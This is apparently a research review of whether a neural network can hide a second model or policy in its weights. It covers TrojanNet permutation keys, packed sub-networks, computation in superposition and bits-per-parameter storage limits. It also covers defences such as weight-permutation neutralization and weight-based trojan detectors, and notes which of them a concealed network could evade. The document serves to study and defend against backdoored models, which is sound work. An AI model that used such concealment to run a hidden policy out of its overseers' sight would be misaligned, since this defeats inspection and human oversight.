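Another approach is to train a detector on the weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes detectors that look for planted behaviour that an input triggers. They ignore the order of the neurons, because an attacker could rearrange them. Some use histograms of the weights, while others learn from the raw weights and performed better. Shuffling the weights doesn't change their histogram, so a histogram can't reveal the key. But a host trained for two tasks may have a different histogram from one trained for a single task. For instance, it may have fewer weights near zero, because a weight that is useless in one order may be needed in the other.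 This would be worth testing, and the NP-completeness result is no reason to expect it to fail.

Studying the public network's structure is less promising. The forum post *[Linkpost] TrojanNet* raises the concern that such hiding techniques counter methods that explain a network by dividing it into modules. The secret network uses the same weights as the public network, so it has no separate module to find.

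An inspector can also try to disable a hidden network without knowing whether one exists. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, and rearranging their connecting weights to match, leaves the public function unchanged but moves the weights, so a key that depends on their positions will point to the wrong ones. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) used this method to disrupt malware stored in a network's weights, with almost no effect on accuracy. It moved 80% of the weights in ResNet-50 and about 60% in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same kind of defence.

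In language models, a payload could survive in the weights that stayed in place. To prevent this, Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, also reordered the numbers that pass from layer to layer, using the same permutation throughout the network. Together with reordering inside the layers, this moves every weight. The model would behave exactly the same in perfect arithmetic, and in practice rounding errors change its behaviour only slightly.

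All three papers are about malware, not hidden networks. The defence should work on a TrojanNet for the same reason, and probably better, because a network with most of its weights in the wrong places is unlikely to work. It would break a legitimate key like that of El Feghali and colleagues just as effectively. Choudhary and colleagues recommend the same general strategy of neutralizing hidden behaviour without first detecting it, but for behaviour activated by a trigger. Reordering would leave that behaviour intact because it is part of the public function.

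Further training is less certain to remove the hidden network. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes fine-tuning as a defense against the transposed model, but in the original experiments ordinary fine-tuning on the main task worked only for convolutional networks. In a TrojanNet, each change that improves the public task affects the secret task almost like a random change, so enough training on the public task alone should degrade the hidden network. Guo and colleagues avoided this by applying the key at every training step and including the secret task in the loss.

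The hidden network also needs the key every time it runs. In ordinary use the weights stay in their public order, and the second network computes nothing until someone outside uses the key to rearrange them. A concealed second policy would have to switch itself on and run with the weights in their ordinary order.

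## Separate circuits that run in the same forward pass

As with a TrojanNet, the other packed models need something outside the network to select them. This is true even in the experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, where a program inferred the right mask from the image. A network that switches between two models by itself has only one forward pass, a single trip of the input through the layers, in which to hold both models, select the one that should act and keep the other from interfering.

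The weights can't change during the pass, which rules out some of the most space-efficient methods. In PackNet, two tasks can use the same neuron with different weights because the program zeroes the weights that the current task doesn't use. A plain network can't zero individual weights during the pass. Its features can push a neuron's sum below zero, but that turns off the whole neuron, so none of its outgoing weights have any effect. Circuits that run in the same pass must therefore either use separate neurons or share neurons with some error.

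### Sub-networks with their own inputs and outputs

Havasi and colleagues avoid the selection problem by running every sub-network on every pass. Their design, in which one network classifies several images at once, goes by the name multi-input multi-output, or MIMO. To train M sub-networks, they draw M images independently, join them into one input and give the network M output heads, one per image. The loss adds up the errors of the heads:

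L(θ) = E[Σₘ −log p(yₘ | x₁, …, x_M)] + R(θ)

For each head, the features of the other images would only add noise, so training suppresses them. Only the first and last layers have weights assigned to a particular image from the start. The neurons in between divide into sub-networks during training. After training, the network receives M copies of the same image and averages its M answers.

Almost all of the main network's 8,190 internal sums responded to only one image, which is the best evidence that the sub-networks were independent. The sub-networks' predictions also differed about as much as those of separately trained networks do. But the sub-networks all had the same task, so the experiment does not show how a network would be divided between two unrelated tasks.

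| | One ordinary network | MIMO, answers averaged | Four separate networks, answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.4% (three sub-networks) | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 82.0% (three sub-networks) | 82.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 77.5% (two, partly sharing features) | 77.5% |
| Time per CIFAR image | 0.632 ms | 0.639 ms | 2.536 ms |

The individual sub-networks slowly get worse as their number, M, rises, but averaging their answers hides this. The averaged answer was best with two to four sub-networks. Havasi and colleagues also tried penalising the weights more heavily, which limits a network's capacity. Accuracy then fell faster in networks with more sub-networks, as expected if those networks had less capacity to spare.

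Havasi and colleagues report that ResNet-50 lacks the capacity for two independent sub-networks on ImageNet, although Guo and colleagues had packed four easier tasks into the same type of network with little loss. Havasi's group therefore gave both heads the same image 60% of the time during training. This let the heads share features, which raised accuracy but made them less independent. A version of the network with twice as many filters had more capacity and gained less from this sharing.

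### Why the shares shrink with the square

So few sub-networks fit partly because dividing a layer between them leaves many of its weights unusable. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If it is split between two sub-networks of half the width, each has 500 inputs and 500 outputs and uses 500 × 500 = 250,000 weights, so together they use half the layer. The other 500,000 weights connect the neurons of one sub-network to those of the other, and must be zero or cancel out for the two to stay independent.

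With M equal sub-networks, each gets 1/M of the neurons but only 1/M² of the weights.

| Sub-networks | Neurons for each | Weights for each | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |

Havasi and colleagues estimated from pruning that a network has room for three or four sub-networks, which seems too high in light of this. Their estimate assumes 20 to 30% of the connections for each sub-network, but four sub-networks with separate neurons would each have only 6.25% of the weights. The shuffled networks of Guo and colleagues run one at a time, and each of K networks behaved as if it had 1/K of the host's capacity, so four would get a quarter each.

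Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021), in *Ex uno plures*, divided the weights of a network instead of its neurons. They gave each of five sub-networks a fifth of the weights and ran them one after another, each with its own mask, so each image needed five passes. On CIFAR-100, the averaged answers of a divided ResNet-18 were 77.7% accurate, compared with 73.8% for a MIMO network and 73.0% for an ordinary one. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a divided ResNet-50 reached 63.2%, while the MIMO network (54.0%) did worse than the ordinary one (56.3%). The comparison isn't a clean test of the square law, because Zhang and colleagues also pruned their sub-networks and froze the final layer, and both steps can improve accuracy.

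An unequal division wastes fewer weights than an equal one. If a second sub-network takes a tenth of the neurons, it gets 1% of the weights and the main one keeps 81%. The remaining 18% connect the two. These weights could be useful if one sub-network took the other's features as input, but then the two would no longer be independent.

### Many small circuits

Far more circuits can run in one pass if they are small and only a few are active at a time. If the host has D neurons in each layer and each circuit needs d of them, D/d circuits fit when each has its own neurons. Computation in superposition means running more circuits than that by having them share neurons.

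A layer can store many more features than it has neurons. Each stored feature gets its own direction in the space of the layer's outputs, and a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) notes that the number of features a layer can represent may grow exponentially with its width, provided few are active at once. Computing new features from the stored ones takes far more neurons than storing them, so the number of features a layer can store is an overestimate of how many its circuits can compute.

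One general construction works as follows. Each neuron of a small circuit gets S neurons of the host, which all carry its value, and a later layer recovers the value by averaging them. The allocation ensures that any two circuits share at most one of the S neurons, and it changes from layer to layer so that no circuit keeps the same neighbours. The host's weight matrix is a sum over all T circuits:

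W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ

Here Uₜ averages the host neurons that belong to circuit t, wₜ is the circuit's own weight matrix, and Eₜ copies each result to S neurons of the next layer. The sum resembles the one in parameter superposition, with Uₜ and Eₜ in place of the keys. But there is no key to choose, because every circuit's weights act on every pass, even when the circuit isn't in use.

### How the errors grow

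Sharing neurons causes an overlap error. Suppose S is 6, and an active circuit shares one host neuron with an idle one. If that neuron carries the value 1, the idle circuit reads 1/6 instead of 0. The chance of such an overlap is about S²d/D, and the squared error is 1/S², so one active circuit adds about d/D to the average squared error of every other circuit. With z active circuits, an idle circuit has an average squared error of about zd/D. An active circuit has about (z − 1)d/D, because only the other active circuits add to its error.

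The larger error comes from idle circuits passing this noise on. The false value in an idle circuit goes through that circuit's weights, which are still part of W, and lands on neurons that active circuits use. Each idle circuit returns a fraction d/D of its own squared error. With T circuits, the active ones receive about

T × (d/D) × (zd/D) = zTd²/D²

for typical weights, and they receive it again in every later layer. The noise in the idle circuits does not build up in the same way, as long as it stays small.

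This propagation error first appears in layer 2. A designer or training can arrange the inputs so that layer 1 works from exact values and produces only overlap error, but layer 2 computes with values that already contain noise. Experiments on networks with one layer of computation therefore don't test the main difficulty.

Idle circuits must also resist noise. If they passed on everything they received, noise would spread among all T circuits, and each layer would multiply the error by about √(Td/D). Superposition requires Td to be larger than D, so this factor is above 1 and the error would grow exponentially. With 500 circuits of width 4 in a host of width 1,000, the error would grow by about 41% per layer. The usual protection is a negative bias, which keeps a neuron at zero unless its input is large enough. Noise can then pass only through neurons that active circuits are using.

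The same reasoning suggests that each circuit should use only a small fraction of the host's neurons, since any neuron that can receive a signal can also pick up noise. Preliminary training experiments support this, as toy networks with one layer of computation spread their circuits over many neurons but concentrated them on a few once the experimenter added noise to the inputs.

The average error stays small if zTd²/D² is small. For every circuit to work on every input, the estimate needs another factor of z and a logarithm, so z²T log(T)d²/D² must be small. The number of circuits is then limited to roughly

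T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

if one ignores constants and logarithms. With one active circuit, this means that the circuits together can have about as many weights as the host, Td² against D² in each layer. Having three active at a time cuts the limit to a ninth.

### A limit from counting parameters

Adler and Shavit derive a limit of similar form without assuming a particular construction. In their main task, the network receives m true-or-false inputs and must compute m′ outputs, each of which is true when both inputs in a particular pair are true. The same architecture has to handle every possible list of pairs, so its parameters must specify which pairs to combine. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs. Specifying an ordered list of a thousand different pairs takes about 1,000 × log₂(499,500), or 18,900 bits, which is about 19 bits per output.

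In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits, even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction (less than half) of the inputs in a suitable test set. A network with a fixed number of square layers, n neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per parameter can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n outputs. The proof counts functions without restricting how the network computes them, so the limit holds for any nonlinearity or wiring pattern.

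They also give a construction that comes close to this limit when at most two inputs are true, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. For most outputs, it uses what they call an output channel, a random set of neurons assigned to one output that overlaps with other outputs' sets. Each of the output's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set when it is true, and a bias subtracts 1, so the sum is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 or less otherwise. Averaging over the set and applying a threshold then removes the noise from overlapping channels, so errors don't accumulate over further layers. With up to v true inputs, the number of neurons grows by a further factor of order v2ᵛ log m, where v2ᵛ is 8 for two true inputs and 10,240 for ten.

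Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks. A single task can need a much smaller network. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of d inputs, about d²/2 outputs in all, with a width that grows only about as fast as √d. The list of all pairs is fixed, so the parameters don't have to specify it. Unrelated models have no such regularity, so the number of parameters is the more relevant limit for them.

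Formulas of this kind can also be poor guides to real sizes. A related construction by Hänni and colleagues has a width of order log⁸ d. Shi and colleagues note that log⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million inputs, if the logarithm is base 2.

### A hand-coded test

Hand-built networks give a better idea of practical capacity. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* presents a network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names, and notes that few concrete examples exist. Another hand-coded network tests the general construction described above, with D = 1,000 and d = 4. Dedicated neurons would allow 250 circuits. The formula D²/(z²d²) gives 62,500 with one active circuit, 15,625 with two and about 6,900 with three.

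Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, once per layer, if the circuit is on. Two of its four neurons carry the vector. The other two maintain an on-indicator, a number a that should be 1 when the circuit is on and 0 when it is off. Each layer refreshes it with the rule

new a = ReLU(2a − 0.5) − ReLU(2a − 1.5)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An indicator of 0.2 becomes 0 and one of 0.9 becomes 1, so the rule erases errors up to 0.25. An indicator of 0.4 becomes 0.3 and survives. When the indicator is 0, a negative bias also keeps the two vector neurons at zero.

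The test packed 557 circuits into the network, with S = 6. That is 2.2 times the number that dedicated neurons allow, but less than 1% of 62,500. The baseline for the errors is a guess that is always the zero vector. With one circuit active, all 557 beat this guess for the first two rotations, and the average circuit beat it for four of the five. With two active, the first rotation was the only one for which every circuit beat it. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat it for the first rotation.

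These failures are too large to come from a steady accumulation of noise. For one active circuit, T(d/D)² is about 0.009, so five layers should add a mean squared error of no more than about 0.045. By the fifth rotation, the average circuit did no better than the guess, which has an error of 1. The formula assumes that idle circuits stay off, but they didn't in the test.

False activation seems to begin with the on-indicators of idle circuits. If an idle circuit shares a neuron with one active circuit, its indicator is 1/6, which is below the threshold. If it shares neurons with two active circuits, its indicator is 1/3, and part of that signal gets past the threshold. Each host neuron also serves about 13 circuits here, so weak false signals from several of them can add up in one neuron before the bias is applied. Once an idle neuron switches on, it lets through more noise, which can switch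 on others, and the errors grow faster and faster.

One of the network's designers later put the reliable range at T(d/D)² below 0.004, without specifying z. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, while dedicated neurons would fit 250, so the construction gained nothing at this size in the range where it was reliable. It may do better in wider networks, because the limit grows with the square of D, while the number of dedicated circuits grows only in proportion to D. If the same threshold held at D = 10,000, up to 25,000 circuits would fit, ten times as many as with dedicated neurons. However, the construction was tested at only one-tenth of that width, so the threshold may not hold there.

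Constants and logarithms account for some of the gap between 62,500 and 250. Including the logarithm alone would lower the first figure to about 7,000. More error correction might also help. The network could store the on-indicators separately at the start and copy them from layer to layer, which would stop idle circuits from switching on, but this works only if the set of active circuits never changes during the pass. Extra layers could also clean up the noise, but they add computation and can restore only values from a fixed list, such as 0 and 1, so they couldn't restore an arbitrary angle.

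The test also leaves out the hardest part of internal selection, which is determining which circuits to use. Its input specifies which circuits are on, and the network only has to preserve that information. In a real network, earlier computations would have to determine which later circuits to use. Language models appear to contain such switches, including features that detect whether a name is familiar and control whether the model retrieves facts about it.

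### One circuit at a time, without errors

*Ping pong computation in superposition*, a later post, removes the noise completely when exactly one circuit is active. It divides each layer into blocks of d neurons and assigns every circuit a pair of blocks, i and j. The circuit's data start in block i and alternate between the two blocks from layer to layer. The weights between the blocks perform the circuit's computation. The input also contains codes for i and j, which put a large negative bias on all other blocks, so the idle neurons stay at exactly zero.

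This uses the weights that MIMO networks leave idle. A weight has no effect if the neuron at either end is inactive, so choosing a pair of blocks selects one rectangle of the weight matrix. With B blocks there are B² ordered pairs, each with its own weights. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with d = 4, each of the two codes needs one neuron per block, which leaves room for 166 blocks and about 27,500 circuits. A more compact code for one of the two blocks would allow more circuits.

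That figure is a calculation, and the post reports a test only on one-layer networks with random circuits. A deep version also needs extra layers to move the input to the right block and the output back to a fixed position, and most of the weights in the first and last layers are wasted. Still, the construction shows that a capacity near D²/d² does not require huge networks or depend on unknown constants, provided that one circuit runs at a time and the input identifies it. The construction does not extend directly to several circuits running at once.

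In the comments, the post's author objected that if the input can carry an arbitrary code for each circuit, the code could contain all of the circuit's weights, and the network would need only a general-purpose emulator to run them. The packed models would then be stored in the input, not in the host. A possible repair is to limit the input to the data and a code just long enough to identify which circuit to run.

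### What training finds

None of these constructions shows that training would produce such circuits. Shi and colleagues review experiments on whether it does. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs separately, and it did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the task, and found that it disappeared without the mixing.

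Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the task without mixing and found that the result depended on the loss. The network handled only half of the 100 inputs when trained with squared error. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all of them. Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 inputs, much like the hand-built designs. However, this network had only one layer, so it didn't have to stop noise from spreading between layers.

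Large trained networks may not come near the theoretical limits either. Early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent parts rarely found more parts than neurons in a layer. A model can also store many facts without a separate circuit for each. For example, facts whose answer is "Paris" can share the neurons that produce that answer. They then take less capacity to store, but they are not independent.

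### Two large policies

The theory of computation in superposition covers many small circuits that are rarely active, but not two large policies. If each policy needs half the host's width, D/d is 2, and the formula D²/(z²d²) gives four policies with one active. But its derivation assumes that z is much smaller than D/d, which is impossible when z is at least 1 and D/d is only 2. It also assumes that each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons, so that an idle circuit can stay off while an active one runs. Two policies that each use most of the neurons would overlap almost everywhere.

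The block construction works at this size if we ignore the few neurons needed for the codes. Two blocks have four ordered pairs, so four half-width policies could run one at a time, twice as many as fit side by side. But each would have only half the neurons and a quarter of the weights, no more than a sub-network has in a MIMO network that takes two images.

Selection, on the other hand, should be easier with two policies than with hundreds of circuits. False activation was a problem in the hand-coded test because 557 on-indicators had to share neurons. A network with two policies needs only one indicator, and dedicating neurons to it would take up very little of the network's capacity. The network would still have to compute the right value for the indicator from the input, and none of these constructions includes that step.

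## How much is stored, and where

A selector needs storage too, and it can hold more of a packed model than the shared weights do. In the extreme case, the selector is a complete list of the second model's weights, and the host contributes nothing. Anyone who claims that a second model fits into a network for free therefore has to count everything it takes to get the model back:

total storage = bits in the shared weights + bits in the selectors

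A random key drawn before training can't contain any information about the task, but a mask or permutation fitted to the task can contain as much as its length in bits allows. If a short random seed is enough to regenerate the key, mask or permutation that selects a packed model, that model must be stored in the shared weights.

The table gives this account for the main methods, assuming ordinary 32-bit weights and N tasks.

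| Method | Bits in the shared weights | Bits in the selector | Growth per added task | Can a short seed regenerate the selector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding models with plus-and-minus-one keys | 32 per weight | 1 per input of each layer, for each task | 1,000 bits for a layer with 1,000 inputs, or only a seed | Yes |
| Adding keyed differences to a shared base | 32 per weight for the base, and nearly as much again for the sum | A seed for each task | A seed | Yes |
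| PackNet | 32 per weight | At most log₂N per weight | 17 MB for the second task in VGG-16, 17 MB more for the next two together | No |
| Masks over a trained network | 32 per weight | 1 per weight, for each task | 17 MB in VGG-16 | No |
| Masks over random weights | Only a seed | 16 per kept weight, for each task | About 2 MB in ResNet-50 | No |
| Shuffling with a seeded permutation | 32 per weight | A few hundred in all, for each task | A few hundred bits | Yes |
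| Shuffling with a fitted permutation | 32 per weight | 13.7 per weight in a layer of 36,864 weights | 506,000 bits for that layer | No |
| Sub-networks side by side | 32 per weight | None | Extra input and output weights | No selector needed |

PackNet and the masks over a trained network also store an output layer for each task, which the table leaves out.

A seed could also regenerate the full rotations that Cheung and colleagues tried as keys, though this would take extra computation and working memory. The rotations contain no information about the task, however large they are.

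### PackNet's labels

PackNet needs less than one mask per task because a weight that serves one task also serves every later one, so it only has to record the first task that uses each weight. With N tasks, this label takes at most log₂N bits per weight, which is one bit for two tasks and two bits for four.

The layers of VGG-16 that the tasks share have about 134 million weights and take up 537 MB. Labelling each weight with its task takes 34 MB at two bits per weight, a sixteenth of the size of the network. In practice, Mallya and Lazebnik used a whole byte where one or two bits would have been enough, because their software couldn't store anything smaller. When half of the ImageNet weights and three quarters of each later task's weights are pruned, most of the weights in use belong to ImageNet, the first task, so a code that gave the most common label the fewest bits would reduce the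 labels to about 20 MB.

A random seed can't regenerate PackNet's labels, because they depend on which weights were small after training. But most of what the network learned for the later tasks is in the weights, so PackNet stores its tasks in the host.

### Masks over random weights

With masks over random weights, everything learned is stored in the masks. Wortsman and colleagues report 195 MB of masks for a hundred ImageNet tasks, or about 2 MB per task. Deleting a task's mask leaves no trace of the task in the weights.

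Each of the hundred tasks is in effect a separate file that one random network decodes. The files are small, but total storage grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as it does with separate networks.

The mask files could be smaller still, at about 0.75 MB per task. Wortsman and colleagues store the position of each kept weight as a 16-bit number, so a 2 MB mask lists just under a million of the network's 25.6 million weights, or about 4%. Specifying which weights are kept takes at most 0.23 bits for each weight in the network, by the formula −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share kept.

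Their Hopfield network keeps the masks in a memory of fixed size, but this does not avoid the storage problem. The memory needed grows with the square of the mask's length, so masks over the 315,000 weights of their smaller digit network would need about 10¹¹ numbers. They therefore gave each mask one entry per neuron instead of one per weight. A memory of fixed size also can't hold an unlimited number of unrelated masks, because it has a fixed number of bits.

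### What a permutation can carry

A layer with n weights has n! possible orders, so specifying one of them takes log₂(n!) bits, which is approximately

n × (log₂n − 1.44)

For the layer of 36,864 weights that Guo and colleagues use as their example, log₂n is 15.17. The permutation can therefore carry about 506,000 bits, or 13.7 per weight. Larger layers can carry more per weight, such as 18.5 bits in a layer of a million weights.

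This is why Guo and colleagues could shuffle the weights of a harmless network into an approximate copy of a second network trained on another task. The permutation holds the information about that task, which came from the second network and was never in the harmless one.

The permutation didn't need its full 13.7 bits per weight. Guo and colleagues rounded all weights to two decimal places to speed up the matching, and the shuffled networks still reached roughly 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If a layer's weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, rounding would leave only 21 different values, so the matching could transfer at most log₂21, or about 4.4, bits per weight about the second network.

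A permutation seeded by a 256-bit key looks just as scrambled, but such keys can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the layer's 2^506,049 possible orders. If an order had to get only a thousand yes-or-no choices right to work, one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would work by luck, and the chance that any key produced one would be at most 2⁻⁷⁴⁴. A classifier that a short key retrieves is therefore almost certainly stored in the weights.

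Each key also needs its own batch normalization constants, which count toward the total storage because they are fitted to the task. ResNet-50 has tens of thousands of them.

### Two bits or four

The 32 bits per weight in the table is the space each weight takes up in the file. Trained weights store much less information than that, and two experiments on language models have measured how much.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured factual knowledge. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a pronoun. Since they drew these at random, no pattern could help a model guess them. The attributes of one person contain 47.6 bits, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ equally likely combinations. They then trained models from scratch on written biographies and calculated how many bits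 each model must have stored to predict as well as it did:

bits stored = N log₂(N₀ / e^a) + N log₂(S₀ / e^b)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the 160 million possible names and S₀ is the number of attribute combinations. The loss on a name is a, and the loss on a person's attributes is b. If a model only guesses the attributes, b = ln S₀ and the second term is zero. A perfect model has b = 0, so the second term adds 47.6 bits per person. With ten million people, the names add 4 bits each, so a perfect model stores 516 million bits.

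At their peak, the models stored just over 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. They ranged from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and their depth and width made little difference. They reached 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact about a thousand times, in varying words, and about 1 bit after a hundred times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left the stored knowledge intact, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

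*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contained 11 bits of information, and each sequence 704. A model's predictions can be used to compress a sequence. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/2,048 takes the full 11. If a training sequence takes 100 bits to encode this way, the model must have memorized the other 604. Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger sets until the total number of bits memorized stopped rising, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

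A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. The average over all models was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased storage by less than a tenth. The reported overall figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the best possible weights.

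It is tempting to explain the gap by saying that usable knowledge takes more room than rote memory. But Allen-Zhu and Li also trained on a single fixed biography per person, which models can recite without being able to answer questions about it, and the result was still about 2 bits. A more likely cause is the length of training. Morris and colleagues presented two billion sequences to each model, which is about 20,000 exposures each in a set of 100,000. Their models also had no English to learn, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models spent some capacity on sentence structure that the formula doesn't count. (Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate made by quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the losses of 16-bit models and tested quantization separately.)

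### Newer measurements and a dispute

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token test and confirmed that training time affects the result. When they trained all the weights of a small model, measured storage rose from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), larger models memorize random sequences faster, and large ones can do so after a single exposure.

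*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found a much lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter. Unlike a measurement of maximum capacity, it did not pick the best moment in training. Results across all these set-ups vary by a factor of about five, so 2 to 4 bits per parameter is a reasonable working range for a well-trained language model, not a fixed value.

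Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA updates, also called adapters, which stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their rank and on which layers they modified. An adapter on a random frozen network at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained one, because the random network's outputs were too small to express a confident prediction. Adding one trainable number to scale up the outputs raised this to 3.23, compared with 2.96 for the pretrained network with the same change. As with masks over random weights, the trained part can store the information even if the frozen part has learned nothing.

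Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to a fixed number of bits per parameter in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, using up to 40,000 exposures and a careful search over training settings. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. They attribute the linear growth found in earlier studies to too little training and tuning.

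However, the experiment's parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate trained list of numbers for every entity and grows with the number of facts. Without the table, the number of weights grows as (log N)² for N facts. At any fixed precision, that many weights can't hold N unrelated facts once N is large, so the table must store most of them. The experiment may well show that earlier studies underestimated capacity, but it doesn't show that a network can store exponentially many facts when the table is counted among its weights.

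Kajitsuka and Sato proved that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N items. A million yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters would have to store a thousand bits each, but real weights have only 16 or 32. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that memorizing N items with fixed-precision weights can take a number of parameters proportional to N.

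Selectors look larger when compared with these measurements. PackNet's two-bit labels are a sixteenth the size of a 32-bit weight, but they are as large as the knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li found in a typical language-model weight. A mask over a trained network takes one bit per weight, a quarter to a half of what a language-model weight stores. The comparison is rough because the masks and labels come from image classifiers, but it suggests that measuring selectors against 32-bit files understates their relative size.

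The measurements also suggest that a language model may have little storage to spare. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 TB of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 3.6 GB. Even allowing for redundancy, the text contains far more information than the weights can hold, so a second model would have to compete for the space. Allen-Zhu and Li observed such competition directly. They tested how much useful knowledge models stored after seeing it a hundred times. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, the models stored a twentieth as much as they did without the useless text. When a special token marked the useful text, they stored half as much.

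### Storing is different from computing

Bits per parameter measure how much a network can remember, not how much it can do. A table of all sums of two three-digit numbers has a million entries. If the answers were unrelated, storing them at 11 bits each would take about 3 million parameters, but a network that has learned to add and carry doesn't need the table. Choosing a chess move by searching through possible continuations takes an enormous number of steps, even though the instructions for the search take little storage.

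A mixture-of-experts network has many blocks of weights but sends each token through only a few of them, so its total number of parameters can grow without increasing the number used for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network with 32 such blocks stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary one, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how well open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters recalled obscure facts. Among the mixture-of-experts models, recall tracked the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token. At a given size, newer models did not recall measurably more than older ones, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning and following instructions. Li's estimates of a model's size can be off by a factor of three, but the results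 fit the idea that models can compress skills but not arbitrary facts.

Extra computation doesn't make up for missing storage. A looped language model runs the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) therefore uses separate tasks to test what such models store and how well they manipulate it. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* proves that its lower limit on the parameters needed for memorization is essentially the same when models write out intermediate steps before answering.

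A second policy would use both storage and computation, in proportions that depend on how much it shares with the first. An independent policy, like the packed models in the experiments, has to store its own skills and facts, which take up space even while it is idle. A policy that uses the main policy's knowledge and skills for a different purpose needs to store only what differs. It would mainly need extra computation, to work out on every pass whether to switch and to plan its actions when it does.

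The training method also affects what a model stores. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, once on worked examples and once with rewards for correct answers. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained on examples stored about three times as much information specific to the training data. The researchers also planted secret numbers in the training answers of a task. Training on examples stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets, while training with rewards stored none, because the model almost never produced a secret by chance and so never earned a reward for one. A policy trained with rewards may therefore use little storage for particular examples, but these experiments don't measure how much storage the skill itself needs.

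## What it costs one model to learn many languages

Bits per parameter limit how much a model can hold, but they don't measure how much worse it gets at one task when it also learns another. For language models, the best measurements of this effect come from multilingual training. Researchers have trained hundreds of models with different numbers of languages, model sizes and amounts of text, and measured the loss on each language separately.

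When a model of fixed size is trained on more and more languages, it eventually gets worse at each one. This decline is known as the curse of multilinguality. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) traces the idea to the 2020 paper by Conneau and colleagues that introduced XLM-R, a model covering 100 languages. In that paper, adding languages at first helped those with little text of their own, before the decline set in. *TabiBERT* (2025) cites later work by Wang and colleagues, who in 2020 attributed the decline to interference between languages that compete for the same parameters, and by Chang and colleagues, who in 2024 observed it across 10,000 models and 250 languages.

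### A scaling law that counts languages

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, added the number of languages to such a formula. They trained models of eleven sizes, from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on sets of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each language in a set. Using these runs and others with one or two languages, they fitted the loss on any one language as

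L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the language in question. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results.

The first term, L∞, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second is the loss due to the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows, and φ determines how fast it rises with the number of languages. The third is the loss due to limited text. If ψ is negative, text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in this one. With one language (K = 1), the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law.

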